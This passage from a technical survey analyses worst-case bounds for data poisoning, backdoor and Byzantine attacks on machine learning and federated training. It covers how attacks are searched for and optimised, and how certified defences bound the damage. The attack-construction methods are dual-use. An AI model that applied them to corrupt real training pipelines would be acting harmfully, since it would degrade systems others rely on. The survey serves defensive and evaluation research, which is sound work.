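Even a small mismatch can change both the size of the worst case and the attack that causes it. If all test inputs in the threshold example with $s = 0.5$ shift up by 0.3 while the honest clients still report 0, the clean model scores 95.7%. Corrupted clients who push the threshold up to 0.4 raise accuracy to 97.5%. Pushing it down to −0.4 lowers accuracy to 86.3%, a loss of 9.5 points, compared with 3.6 on the unshifted test data. An attacker who does not know the test distribution may well choose the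 wrong direction, but a worst-case bound has to assume the more damaging one.

Flip counts still give a ceiling here if the difference between the two distributions is limited. Suppose no kind of labelled example is more than $\kappa$ times as common in the test data as in some reference distribution. Then the accuracy loss on the test data is at most $\kappa$ times the reference probability of correctly classified examples that can flip. For example, the test set that consisted only of positive inputs between 0 and 0.4 draws on 4.6% of the original distribution, so $\kappa$ is about 22 and the ceiling rises from 4.6 points to 100, which the attack attains. Without a limit on $\kappa$, a single correctly classified input that can flip makes the worst-case loss 100 points, so guarantees over all distributions have to restrict something else.

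Averaging over clients can hide this kind of concentration. Suppose seven of the eight honest clients have only inputs far from the threshold, while the eighth has only positive inputs between 0 and 0.4. An attack that moves the threshold to 0.4 lowers accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on the honest clients' pooled test data, but by 100 points for the eighth client. A correct certificate for the pooled data could therefore be of no use to that client.

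A backdoor attack deliberately exploits a mismatch by training the model to misbehave only on inputs that contain a chosen trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) models this with two Gaussian classes, much like those above but in many dimensions, where the trigger adds a fixed vector to an input. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) uses nearly the same model. The first paper measures accuracy on clean inputs separately from the attack's success on triggered ones, so it in effect uses two test distributions for one model. A certificate for the clean distribution covers triggered inputs only to the extent that they occur in that distribution, and they may hardly occur there before the attack.

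## What a search for attacks proves and what it leaves open

A lower bound on the worst case needs an actual attack, and someone has to find it. The search has two levels, because the attacker chooses the corruption but the training algorithm chooses the model. Let $D$ be the honest data, $a$ the false data, $L$ the training loss and $\mathrm{err}$ the error on the test distribution. A data poisoning attacker wants to solve

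$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathrm{err}\big(\theta(a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(a) \in \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, D \cup a).$$

The inner minimisation is the training run, and the outer maximisation is over the permitted attacks. Optimisation researchers call this a bilevel problem. For a Byzantine attack, the inner level is the whole sequence of training rounds, and the attacker picks new messages in each round.

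If several models fit the data equally well, the formula does not determine which one training returns. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (Solla and Royset, 2026) follows the "optimistic" convention, which breaks ties in favour of whoever controls the upper level. When the attacker controls it, the maximum is based on the most damaging of these models, but a real training run may return a less damaging one.

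Climbing uphill from an arbitrary start reliably finds the maximum if the objective is concave, meaning that averaging two attacks gives one that does at least as much damage as the two do on average. Poisoning problems usually lack this property and are called non-convex. In the threshold example, the two corrupted clients do the most damage if both report 2 or both report −2. The average of those two attacks is for both to report 0, which does no damage. Realistic problems can have many separate peaks. Most searches also replace accuracy with a smoother quantity such as the loss, for the same reason that training does.

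If a search finds an attack that lowers accuracy by 12 points, then $\Delta^* \ge 12$, however the search found it. This conclusion requires only that the attack belongs to $\mathcal{A}$ and that someone retrained the model under it and measured its accuracy on fresh test data. Attacks that the search did not evaluate may lower accuracy further.

### A greedy attack and its counterexample

*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) studies a poisoning problem small enough to solve exactly. A database that stores keys in sorted order can use a "learned index" instead of a conventional one. The learned index fits a straight line to the positions of the keys, predicts where a key should be and then searches nearby. Position as a function of key is, up to scaling, the cumulative distribution function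 of the data.

The attacker knows every key and may insert up to $\lambda$ new integers between the smallest and the largest, without duplicates. Each insertion moves all larger keys up by one position, so a single false key changes many of the values that the line has to fit. The attacker wants to maximise the mean squared error of the refitted line over all stored keys, its own included. This is a training loss, so the results do not bound test accuracy. But the problem has the same two levels, and here the inner one has a closed formula:

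$$E = \mathrm{Var}(r) - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, r)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)},$$

where $x$ stands for the keys and $r$ for their positions.

In 2022 Kornaropoulos and colleagues proposed a greedy attack on this problem. It inserts one key at a time, always the one that raises the error most. They had no proof that the result was optimal for several keys, but it matched a brute-force search on every dataset they tested. Sato and colleagues found a set of seven keys on which it fails: 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. The formula gives these errors for insertions of up to two keys:

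| Inserted keys | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1281 |
| 12 | 0.2984 |
| 37 | 0.2977 |
| 12 and 37 | 0.3912 |
| 12 and 10 (greedy) | 0.5600 |
| 37 and 38 (optimal) | 0.6018 |

The greedy attack first adds key 12, which raises the error by 0.0007 more than key 37 would. It never removes a key, so it can no longer reach the best pair, which does not include 12. Adding 37, at the other end of the range, as the second key does not help, because 37 raises the error by 0.17 when added to the clean keys but by only 0.09 once 12 is in place. The attack therefore adds 10 and finishes with 93% of the largest possible error. It could have reached the optimum if it had started with 37.

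Brute-force checks on a few datasets could easily miss a failure of this kind. Sato and colleagues later computed the true optimum in 3,000 small cases, and the greedy attack always reached at least 93.3% of it.

### From the list of attacks to a theorem

For the seven keys, optimality is easy to prove. The permitted range has 31 free integers, so an attacker can insert one of 465 pairs, one of 31 single keys, or nothing. Evaluating all 497 attacks proves which one is optimal. But with 50 keys spread over a range of 1,000 and five insertions, there are about six trillion attacks to evaluate.

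A structure theorem can shorten the list by ruling out most attacks without evaluating them. As one false key moves through the gap between two neighbouring keys, its value changes but every key keeps its position. Sato and colleagues prove that the error then either rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls and then rises. The error is therefore largest at an edge of the gap, directly beside an existing key.

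For several insertions they extend the argument to blocks. If an unbroken run of false keys touches no legitimate key, moving the whole run one step to the left or one step to the right increases the error. In an optimal attack, every false key must therefore sit beside a legitimate key or be connected to one through other false keys. With $n$ legitimate keys, this leaves at most

$$\binom{2n-2+\lambda}{\lambda}$$

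candidates. For the seven keys that is 91, and for the case with six trillion attacks it is about 88 million, which a computer can check. The theorem does not rescue the greedy attack, because {10, 12} and {37, 38} both have the required form. Only the remaining enumeration shows which is worse.

The proofs for the threshold example and for Suya and colleagues' Gaussian theorem worked the same way, but they left so few possibilities that a formula could resolve them.

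With 1,000 keys, even the shortened list is far too long. Sato and colleagues therefore compute a ceiling on the error, in two steps that each make the attacker stronger. They first allow false keys to duplicate one another and the legitimate keys. Then they reverse the order of play. In the real problem the line adapts to the attack, whereas in the relaxed one the line has to commit to a slope $w$ before the attacker moves:

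$$\max_{a} \min_{w} E(a, w) \;\le\; \min_{w} \max_{a} E(a, w).$$

Here $E(a,w)$ is the error with the best intercept for that slope. The inequality holds because the attacker can do no worse by moving second. The inequality is useful because the attacker's best reply to a fixed slope is either to put all the false keys on one existing key or to divide them between the smallest and the largest. The number of cases to check therefore grows only in proportion to $n+\lambda$.

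For the seven keys and two insertions, this ceiling is 0.660. The greedy attack and the ceiling alone show that the worst case lies between 0.560 and 0.660. If the two numbers had been equal, they would have proved the greedy attack optimal without any enumeration. Almost all the slack in the ceiling comes from allowing duplicates, since placing both false keys on 36 would produce an error of 0.659.

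On datasets of 1,000 keys, the upper bound exceeded the error caused by the greedy attack by 3% on average and by at most 25%. The gap widened when Sato and colleagues varied the number of keys, and in the worst trial the greedy attack reached 64% of the bound. The gap alone is not enough to tell whether the attack was weak or the bound was loose. On small datasets, where the optimum is known, the weak attack and the loose bound each contribute a few per cent.

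Sato and colleagues also noticed that optimal attacks tend to consist of at most three blocks of false keys, one at each end of the range and one somewhere between. The best attack of this form matched the true optimum in all 3,000 small cases, a better record than the greedy attack's. They then looked for exceptions and found a set of 30 keys for which the best two insertions are isolated points that do not fit the pattern. A search limited to attacks of this form can therefore miss the worst case, even though it would have found it in all 3,000 small cases. For the relaxed problem, which allows duplicates, they know of no exception and conjecture that some attack of this form is always optimal.

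### What 2,000 random attacks support

Solla and Royset compare a guided search with a random one on a regression task. The learner fits a linear model with 50 features to 100 training examples, with penalties that keep the weights small. The attacker may alter the numbers the model learns to predict, as long as the squares of the changes add up to no more than 100. It tries to maximise the squared error on 100 validation examples that it knows. Averaged over five datasets, the error was 8.48 without an attack. The best of 2,000 random attacks raised it to 11.3. The guided search, which estimates how the trained model responds to small changes in the data, raised it to between 16.0 and 17.0, depending on the version of the search.

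Now imagine a team that ran only the random search and wants to know how much better an attack could be. If attacks that beat a certain level of damage have probability $p$ under the sampling distribution, then $N$ independent draws all miss them with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% for $N = 2{,}000$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/2000} \approx 0.0015.$$

With 95% confidence, a random draw from the sampling distribution has less than a 0.15% chance of producing an attack more damaging than the strongest one sampled. This bound is correct even though the guided search found attacks that raise the error three times as much, because it applies only to random draws, not to an attacker who optimises.

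High dimension makes the difference large. Suppose for simplicity that the damage is proportional to how far the 100 changes point in one particular direction, and that each random attack uses the full budget in a uniformly random direction. The best of 2,000 draws then typically achieves about a third of the maximum damage. Each draw has roughly a one in 20 million chance of achieving at least half the maximum, so almost certainly none of the 2,000 would. Random search also achieved about a third of the guided search's increase in the experiment, but the match may be a coincidence because the true error is not proportional to the changes. Sato and colleagues saw a similar contrast in the speed of their index. False keys equal to 20% of the data slowed lookups by a factor of up to 1.6 when an algorithm placed them, but had hardly any effect when placed randomly.

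Bayesian optimisation is a common compromise when each training run takes a lot of compute. It fits a statistical model to the damage done by the attacks tried so far and uses the model to select the next one. This usually takes fewer runs than random sampling, but the draws are no longer independent, so even the 0.15% statement no longer applies. The model does estimate how much damage an untried attack might do, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how smoothly damage varies across attacks, and the method can be run without proving them.

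The guided search can also miss the worst attack. Solla and Royset prove, under technical conditions, that it converges to stationary points, where no small change to the attack gives a first-order improvement. Such a point may be only a local maximum. They ran the search on two mathematically equivalent formulations of the same poisoning problem, which therefore have the same maximum. The average error was about 17 with one formulation and about 16 with the other, so at least some runs on the second must have stopped short of the maximum. In a separate experiment on tuning two penalties, a closely related algorithm sometimes ended more than 20% worse than a grid search over 441 settings.

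The figure of 17.0 is therefore also a lower bound on the worst case, though not yet a strict one, because the attacks exceed their budget of 100 by about 0.003. Making it strict would require shrinking the changes very slightly and retraining. For a claim about new data, the relevant error is the 13.3 that the same attacks produced on 300 fresh test examples.

### The largest shift in one round

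In federated learning the attacker acts in every round, and a search over complete strategies quickly becomes unmanageable. A natural shortcut is to find the most damaging messages for the current round and do the same again in the next. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024), in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, develop this approach for arbitrary aggregation rules. They borrow the sensitivity curve, which the statistician John Tukey introduced to measure how much an estimate changes when one observation joins the sample. For honest messages $Y$, corrupted messages $Z$ and $N$ messages in all, their version is

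$$\mathrm{sc}(Y, Z) = N\,\big[F(Y \cup Z) - F(Y)\big],$$

where $F$ is the aggregation rule. They define an optimal attack as one that moves the aggregate as far as possible, and prove that maximising the length of the sensitivity curve finds it if all corrupted parties send the same message. The proof takes one line, because the two quantities differ only by a constant factor.

"Optimal" here refers to a narrower problem than the one the attacker faces. It assumes that all corrupted parties send the same message, and it measures damage by how far the aggregate moves, which can be a poor surrogate for lost accuracy. In the threshold example with shifted test inputs, raising the threshold increased accuracy and lowering it by the same amount reduced accuracy, so an attacker who maximises distance has no reason to prefer the harmful change.

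An attack that is optimal in each round can also be suboptimal over many rounds. Under a given aggregation rule, the attacker can often push the aggregate equally far in several directions, and if it picks among them at random, the pushes partly cancel. Suppose the largest possible push in each round is one unit. A hundred such pushes in independent random directions typically end about 10 units from the start, whereas a hundred in the same direction end 100 units away.

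Schroth and colleagues recognise this problem and add a term that rewards alignment with the previous round's push. Their theorem covers two consecutive rounds. It maximises an upper bound on the combined displacement and neglects the honest parties' gradient steps, an approximation that is accurate only when those steps are very small. Over a long training run, these steps can pull the model back between attacks. The theorem gives a good reason to align the pushes but does not show that the resulting strategy causes the greatest loss of accuracy at the end of training.

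### The strongest attack depends on the aggregation rule

Researchers have previously judged defences robust after testing them only against weak attacks. Krum, the trimmed mean and similar rules cope well with crude attacks such as sign flipping or random noise, but in 2019 an attack called "A Little Is Enough" overturned claims of robustness based on such tests. Zhang and colleagues explain that small changes by a few clients, within the normal variation among honest updates, were enough to disrupt training under both Krum and the trimmed mean. Inner product manipulation, another attack in their survey, exploits guarantees that are too weak to ensure that training works. Several rules had been proved to keep the aggregate within some distance of the honest mean, but when that mean is short, a vector can be close to it and still point the opposite way.

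Seven years later, the attack that exposed weaknesses in those defences is often among the weaker ones. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tests eight attacks, including two versions of its own attack, with 20% of clients corrupted. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points for four of them on the MNIST digits. In every row, these four include the most damaging of the eight.

| Aggregation rule | Fang | Min-Max | XFED (stronger version) | A Little Is Enough |
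|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85.2 | 17.7 | 81.4 | 5.0 |
| Median | 14.3 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 21.3 | 13.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 11.9 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| Clipped clustering | not run | 23.6 | 80.1 | 4.6 |
| FLTrust | not run | 8.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Multi-Krum averages several of Krum's highest-ranked updates, clipped clustering limits the size of updates and groups similar ones, and FLTrust compares updates with one that the server computes from its own small, clean dataset. Fang does the most damage to the mean, the median and the trimmed mean, XFED to Multi-Krum and clipped clustering, and Min-Max to FLTrust. The attack bound for each rule is the largest number in its row. Ranking the rules by any single column would be misleading. For example, clipped clustering looks somewhat worse than the plain mean under Min-Max, but looks like the best rule in the table under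 "A Little Is Enough".

The row for clipped clustering also shows that a respected attack can fall far short of the worst case. Min-Max uses the updates of all the compromised clients, while in XFED each corrupted client works alone, with only the data on its own device and the global models it has received. Anyone able to run Min-Max could run XFED instead, so the worst case for an attacker with Min-Max's information is at least 80.1 points. The strongest of the earlier attacks in the comparison reached only 23.6. The earlier experiments need not have been wrong, since 23.6 was a valid lower bound.

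The ranking also changes with the data and the model. When Mouri and colleagues train the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-10, "A Little Is Enough" becomes the most damaging of the eight attacks against Multi-Krum, at 22.4 points. They find the same attack weak on MNIST, but in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues it is among the most effective on that dataset. In the same benchmark, random noise and sign flipping, the two crudest methods, are among the most effective attacks on CIFAR-10. The two studies use different networks and training set-ups, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement. A developer who wants an attack bound for a particular system has to run the attacks on that system.

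The comparison is least informative for FLTrust, the best-performing rule in the MNIST table. Fang is the only one of the eight attacks that uses knowledge of the aggregation rule, and Mouri and colleagues did not run it against FLTrust. FLTrust lost 8.3 points to attacks that nobody had tuned to it, and a tuned attack might do far more damage or no more.

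## Certificates that over-approximate what training can reach

Only an upper bound can settle how much more damage an untried attack could do. Since nobody can list all the models that attacks on a realistic training run might produce, a certificate uses a larger set that is easier to describe. If $R$ contains the models that permitted attacks can produce, and $\Theta$ contains all of $R$, then

$$\max_{\theta \in R} \mathrm{err}(\theta) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \mathrm{err}(\theta).$$

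The ceiling is never too low, but it can be too high, because the worst model in $\Theta$ may be one that no attack can reach. In the threshold example with $s = 0.5$, where the worst-case accuracy loss is 3.6 points, a proof that the threshold stays between −1 and 1 would certify a loss of at most 22.7 points, which is a valid bound but about six times the actual worst case.

### From test loss to a minimax problem

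Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, built an early certificate of this kind for a single learner. The learner receives $n$ clean examples, $D_c$, and up to $\epsilon n$ false ones, $D_p$. The attacker knows the clean data and the algorithm, and can add examples but not alter existing ones. The learner discards every example outside a feasible set $\mathcal{F}$ and fits a linear classifier $\hat\theta$ to the rest by minimising the hinge loss. With $L(\theta; D)$ for the total loss on a dataset $D$, and with all false examples inside $\mathcal{F}$ (the others have no effect), the argument runs

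$$\text{test loss of } \hat\theta \;\approx\; \tfrac1n L(\hat\theta; D_c) \;\le\; \tfrac1n L(\hat\theta; D_c \cup D_p) \;\approx\; \min_\theta \tfrac1n L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p).$$

The first step swaps fresh examples for the clean training examples. It fails if false data can produce a model that fits the clean sample well and everything else badly. Limiting the length of the weight vector to some $\rho$ prevents this. If no input is longer than $R$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the two losses differ, for all such models at once, by at most

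$$\rho R\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{n}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right).$$

This margin is large enough to matter. A linear classifier can bring the hinge loss of an example to zero only if $\rho R$ is at least 1. When it is, the margin at 95% confidence is at least 0.03 for MNIST-1-7 (13,007 training examples of handwritten ones and sevens) and at least 0.08 for Dogfish (1,800 images). Steinhardt and colleagues treat the step as an approximation and leave the margin out of their numerical ceilings.

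The second step adds the loss on the false examples. Since a loss is never negative, the inequality always holds, and the gap between its two sides is exactly the added loss. This gap is small if the classifier ends up fitting the false examples. On the two image datasets it fit them almost perfectly, except when there were very few.

In the third step, the learner trains on all its clean data, including the examples the filter would have removed. This is harmless if the filter removes nothing important, but that assumption needs checking for each dataset. In one illustration, Steinhardt and colleagues set the filter's thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, which removes at least 30% of it.

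What remains is a game in which the attacker moves first and the learner responds:

$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}} \; \min_\theta \; \tfrac1n L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p).$$

Reversing the order of play can only help the attacker, which is the inequality that Sato and colleagues used for the learned index. Against a fixed model, the attacker's best reply is to put all the false examples on the single feasible point that the model fits worst. So for every $\theta$,

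$$M \;\le\; U(\theta) = \tfrac1n L(\theta; D_c) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Any model at all gives a valid ceiling. The general ceiling by Suya and colleagues comes from the same idea, with the clean classifier as $\theta$ and a rougher estimate of the worst point. In their Gaussian example with 3% false data, $U$ at the clean classifier is $0.20 + 0.03 \times 3 = 0.29$, which improves on their ceiling of 0.35 but is still far above the true error of 2.31%.

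Steinhardt and colleagues tighten the upper bound by searching for a better $\theta$. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the feasible example that the current model fits worst, records $U$, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the clean data and this example together. The collected examples form an attack. The loss it causes is a lower bound on $M$, and the smallest recorded $U$ is an upper bound. For convex losses, the gap between them shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\epsilon n}$, up to a constant. On large datasets, both bounds therefore converge to $M$, but $M$ is a training loss that includes the attacker's own examples.

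### Ceilings of 7% and 10%, and a learner they do not cover

A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an upper bound on the average hinge loss also bounds the error rate. With false examples equal to 30% of the clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues certify an error of at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish, subject to the two approximations. Both classifiers have an error of about 1% without an attack, so the certified accuracy losses are roughly 6 and 9 points. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset.

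These figures apply to a filter that uses the true mean of each class and removes examples too far from it. A real learner has to estimate the means from data that include the false examples. The attacker can therefore shift the estimates until the filter admits points that it would reject if it used the true means.

| Dataset | Class means used by the filter | False examples | Error without attack | Error under the attack found |
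|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| MNIST-1-7 | estimated | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | estimated | 30% | 1% | 22% |
| IMDB film reviews | true | 3% | 12% | 23% |

The 40% is consistent with the 7% ceiling because the ceiling covered a different learner. For the filter with estimated means, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify MNIST-1-7 against small attacks, bounding the training loss at 0.12 for up to 5% false data.

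The IMDB row gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, obtained from an attack. Adding about 750 fake reviews to 25,000 real ones lowered the classifier's accuracy by 11 points, even though the filter used the true class means. The corresponding upper bound on the damage is much higher, partly because it allows fractional word counts, which are impossible in real text. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the classifier's vulnerability to its 89,527 features, many of them irrelevant, which enlarge the feasible set without separating the classes further.

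The certificate also needs the clean data, which a deployed system under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the certificate to test a defence at the design stage. It also needs a convex loss, because the third step of the argument assumes that the learner finds the lowest loss. With a neural network, an attacker might steer training into a poor local minimum, and that step would fail.

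### An interval for every parameter

A certificate can avoid assuming convexity by following the training run itself instead of reasoning about the minimum. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Abstract Gradient Training. The method keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for each parameter, $\theta_L$ and $\theta_U$, and the gap between them widens as training proceeds. The two values are equal at the start because the initial parameters, the order of the examples and settings such as the step size are fixed.

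Each update then takes four steps:

1. Pass the parameter intervals through the layers of the network to bound its output on every example in the batch.
2. Pass those bounds backwards to get an interval for each example's gradient.
3. Bound the average gradient, $[g_L, g_U]$, given that the attacker may alter at most $k$ of the $b$ examples.
4. Move the ends of each parameter interval, with step size $\gamma$:

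$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \gamma\, g_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \gamma\, g_L.$$

The third step depends on what the attacker may do. If it may substitute arbitrary examples, one example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so training must clip every entry of every gradient to $[-\kappa, \kappa]$. The highest possible average is then the sum of the $b-k$ largest upper bounds plus $k\kappa$, all divided by $b$. If the attacker may only shift features or labels by a limited amount, clipping is unnecessary, and the method adds the $k$ largest changes these shifts could cause.

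The final intervals contain every model that a permitted attack can produce. For each test example, the method compares the lowest score that the correct class can receive with the highest score that each other class can receive. If the correct class's lowest score is still the largest, no permitted attack can flip the prediction. The certified accuracy is the share of test examples that pass this check. Like other per-example counts, it can be too pessimistic.

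The budget of $k$ applies to each batch separately, but a guarantee about a whole dataset covers only $k$ altered examples in total, because all the altered examples might land in the same batch.

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of retinal scans. They first trained it without the rarest disease class, then fine-tuned the last layers with that class included, assuming that an attacker could tamper with its images. Each batch held 6,000 images, half of them from the new class. When the attacker could only change labels, the certified accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning until about 600 labels per batch were false, so below that number fine-tuning provably helped whatever the attacker did. Small changes to the pixels of about 500 images (up to 0.02 per pixel) had a similar effect on the certificate, and arbitrary replacements weakened it further.

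The method did less well on the ten MNIST digits. Against label flipping, it certified more than randomised smoothing, an earlier technique for linear models, only when few labels were flipped. It never beat a vote among 3,000 separately trained models, though it needs only one model and usually less than twice the normal training time.

### How the error accumulates

A simple recursion shows why a long training run is hard to certify. Ten clients train a model with step size 0.1, one of them is corrupted, and no update has norm greater than 1. Let $d$ be the distance between the model in the clean run and the model under attack. In each round the corrupted client can replace an update of norm 1 with its opposite, a change of 2. After averaging over ten clients and multiplying by the step size, the fresh damage is at most $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.02$. The honest part of the step also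 acts on the distance built up so far and multiplies it by at most some factor $q$. So

$$d \;\rightarrow\; q\,d + 0.02, \qquad\text{and after } T \text{ rounds}\qquad d_T \le 0.02\,\frac{q^T - 1}{q - 1},$$

or $0.02\,T$ if $q = 1$.

The value of $q$ depends on the curvature of the honest loss. Along a direction in which the curvature is $h$, a gradient step multiplies a small displacement by $1 - \gamma h$. For a smooth loss, $q$ is therefore the largest value of $|1 - \gamma h|$ over all the curvatures that can occur. With $\gamma = 0.1$:

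| Honest loss | Curvature | $q$ | Ceiling after 10 rounds | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, such as logistic loss with a penalty on large weights | 0.5 to 19.5 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Convex, such as logistic loss alone | 0 to 20 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Non-convex, such as a neural network | −1 to 21 | 1.1 | 0.32 | about 2,760 | $5 \times 10^{40}$ |

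A strongly convex loss pulls both runs towards the same minimum, so old damage fades and the ceiling levels off at $0.02/(1-q)$. With a merely convex loss, old damage persists but does not grow. A neural network can have directions of negative curvature, along which two nearby models move apart. (The rule does not cover the plain hinge loss, whose gradient jumps at a kink.)

Neither model can move more than 0.1 per round, so after 100 rounds they are at most 20 apart, whatever the loss. This bound is far below the figure of 2,760, and it is tighter than the recursion with $q = 1.1$ from round 39 onwards. A certificate that adds nothing to what was already known is called vacuous. Even a distance of 20 may allow every prediction to flip, depending on the test distribution.

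A smaller step size does not solve the problem if training then takes proportionally more rounds. With $\gamma = 0.001$ and 10,000 rounds, the ceiling is about 4,400. Having fewer corrupted clients helps only a little. Cutting their share tenfold divides the ceiling by ten, but growth by a factor of 1.1 per round cancels that reduction in another 24 rounds. The gap is smaller in short runs, and after ten rounds the non-convex ceiling is only twice the strongly convex one.

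Attacks on neural networks may do less damage than this. The worst case requires the curvature to be at its worst in every round, along exactly the direction in which the two runs already differ, and real training may take place mostly in regions where nearby models converge. Using this in a proof would require showing that every attacked run stays in such regions.

Interval arithmetic has another weakness, which also affects convex losses. The update subtracts the highest gradient from the lower end of each interval and the lowest gradient from the upper end, so an interval can never become narrower. In effect $q$ is at least 1, even where the true dynamics would shrink the distance.

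In this version of the earlier threshold model, every client has the loss $\tfrac12 t^2$, whose gradient is $t$. Training starts at the best threshold, 0, with step size 0.1. One client in ten may send any number between −1 and 1, and the server clips honest gradients to the same range. If the threshold can be anywhere between $-h$ and $h$, the farthest it can actually be from 0 after the next round is $0.91h + 0.01$, because honest gradients move it towards 0. Interval arithmetic treats the threshold and its gradient as unrelated, so it combines the highest threshold, $h$, with the lowest gradient, $-h$, and gives a bound of $1.09h + 0.01$.

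After 100 rounds, the threshold can be anywhere between −0.11 and 0.11, but the computed interval runs from −8.3 to 8.3 and would be far wider without clipping. With $s = 0.5$, the true worst-case accuracy loss is 0.3 points, while the certified bound is 47.7 points, because a threshold of 8.3 puts almost every input in one class.

For neural networks, the bounds are looser still. The method picks the $k$ most harmful examples separately for each parameter, though a real attacker must choose the same $k$ for all of them. Interval bounds also tend to weaken exponentially with the number of layers, as Sosnin and colleagues note, and they are especially loose for the usual multi-class loss function. The 2024 paper therefore recommends larger batches and fewer passes over the data than is typical. In its regression experiments on household power consumption, the bounds got worse with wider and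 deeper networks and better with larger batches, where the same number of false examples has less weight.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) concede in *Abstract Gradient Training* that interval bounds can be loose or even vacuous, and they extend the method to sets that record how parameters depend on one another. A polytope, for example, can express that two parameters cannot both be at their highest values. The most precise option is to write the whole training run as one optimisation problem, using the intervals to limit the range of each variable, and solve it exactly. The added precision requires a great deal of computation.

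### Attackers who react during training

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) certifies learners that update continuously, one example at a time. Each example has a fixed probability $\epsilon$ of being poisoned, and the attacker chooses the poisoned examples after seeing the current model. The paper bounds the attacker's average gain over an unlimited run, which has no final round at which to measure a distance.

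Their proof assigns a number $\lambda(\theta)$ to every model. Over a long run in which the distribution of models has settled, the rises and falls of $\lambda$ cancel out on average. The average loss $\ell$ therefore cannot exceed the largest value that the loss plus the expected rise in $\lambda$ can take in a single step:

$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \max_{\theta,\, z} \Big( \ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big] - \lambda(\theta) \Big),$$

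where $z$ is the false example and $\theta'$ the next model. This holds for any choice of $\lambda$, and the art lies in finding one that makes the right-hand side small.

A simpler case shows the mechanism. A learner estimates an average with the update $\theta' = (1-\eta)\theta + \eta z$, where honest data have mean 0 and false data can be at most 10. The attacker wants the estimate to be as high as possible, so $\ell(\theta) = \theta$. With $\lambda(\theta) = \theta/\eta$, the terms in $\theta$ cancel and the right-hand side is $10\epsilon$. If 5% of the data are false ($\epsilon = 0.05$), the average estimate is at most 0.5. An attacker who always sends 10 achieves 0.5, so the bound is tight, and watching the model gives the attacker no advantage in this case.

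For their own problems, Bose and colleagues use a quadratic $\lambda$, which reduces the search to a convex optimisation problem. They certify mean estimation and linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights. On pairs of classes from three image datasets, with 1% to 5% false data, the attacks they tried always caused a lower loss than the certificate allowed. A correct proof guarantees this, so it is no evidence that the bounds are close to the worst case. They again certify the hinge loss, and they leave deep networks to future work.

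Interval certificates also cover attackers who react to the model during training, although they have been classed as protection against static attackers, who fix their false data in advance. The intervals allow a fresh choice of $k$ false examples in every batch. With the seed and the honest data fixed, an attacker who knows everything can predict each model before training starts, so reacting to the model gives it no further options.

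### From examples to clients

The interval argument applies to federated rounds almost unchanged. If each client sends one gradient and the server clips every entry to $[-\kappa, \kappa]$ before averaging, a corrupted client can contribute at most $\kappa$ to any entry, whether it computes its message from false data or invents it. The bound for $k$ arbitrary examples among $b$ then becomes a bound for $f$ Byzantine clients among $n$. But one corrupted client in ten has as much weight as 600 false examples in a batch of 6,000, and local training loosens the bound further. If every client takes five steps before reporting, the honest clients' intervals grow at each step, so 20 rounds can accumulate as much slack as 100 single steps.

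Differential privacy gives an upper bound on expected test error without tracking the model's parameters. Sosnin and colleagues cite 2022 work by Xie and colleagues that connects differential privacy to certified robustness in federated learning. A training algorithm is differentially private if random noise hides the influence of any one participant. In the simplest version, changing one participant's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Sosnin and colleagues' 2025 paper adds an allowance for rare failures to this definition. With $f$ corrupted clients, the factor in the simplest version is at most $e^{f\varepsilon}$, and expected test error can grow by at most the same factor.

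Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.5$ per client and the expected error without an attack is 8%. Two corrupted clients can then raise it to at most 21.7%, an accuracy loss of 13.7 points. This certificate bounds accuracy directly and holds for neural networks. With five corrupted clients, the same inequality applied to accuracy instead of error guarantees only 7.6% accuracy. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would improve the guarantee, but it requires more noise, which tends to lower accuracy even without an attack.

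## Exact worst cases by global optimisation

Dividing the permitted attacks into groups and bounding each group separately tightens a loose certificate. Branch-and-bound, the standard method of global optimisation, repeats this until the upper bound on the damage equals the damage done by the best attack found.

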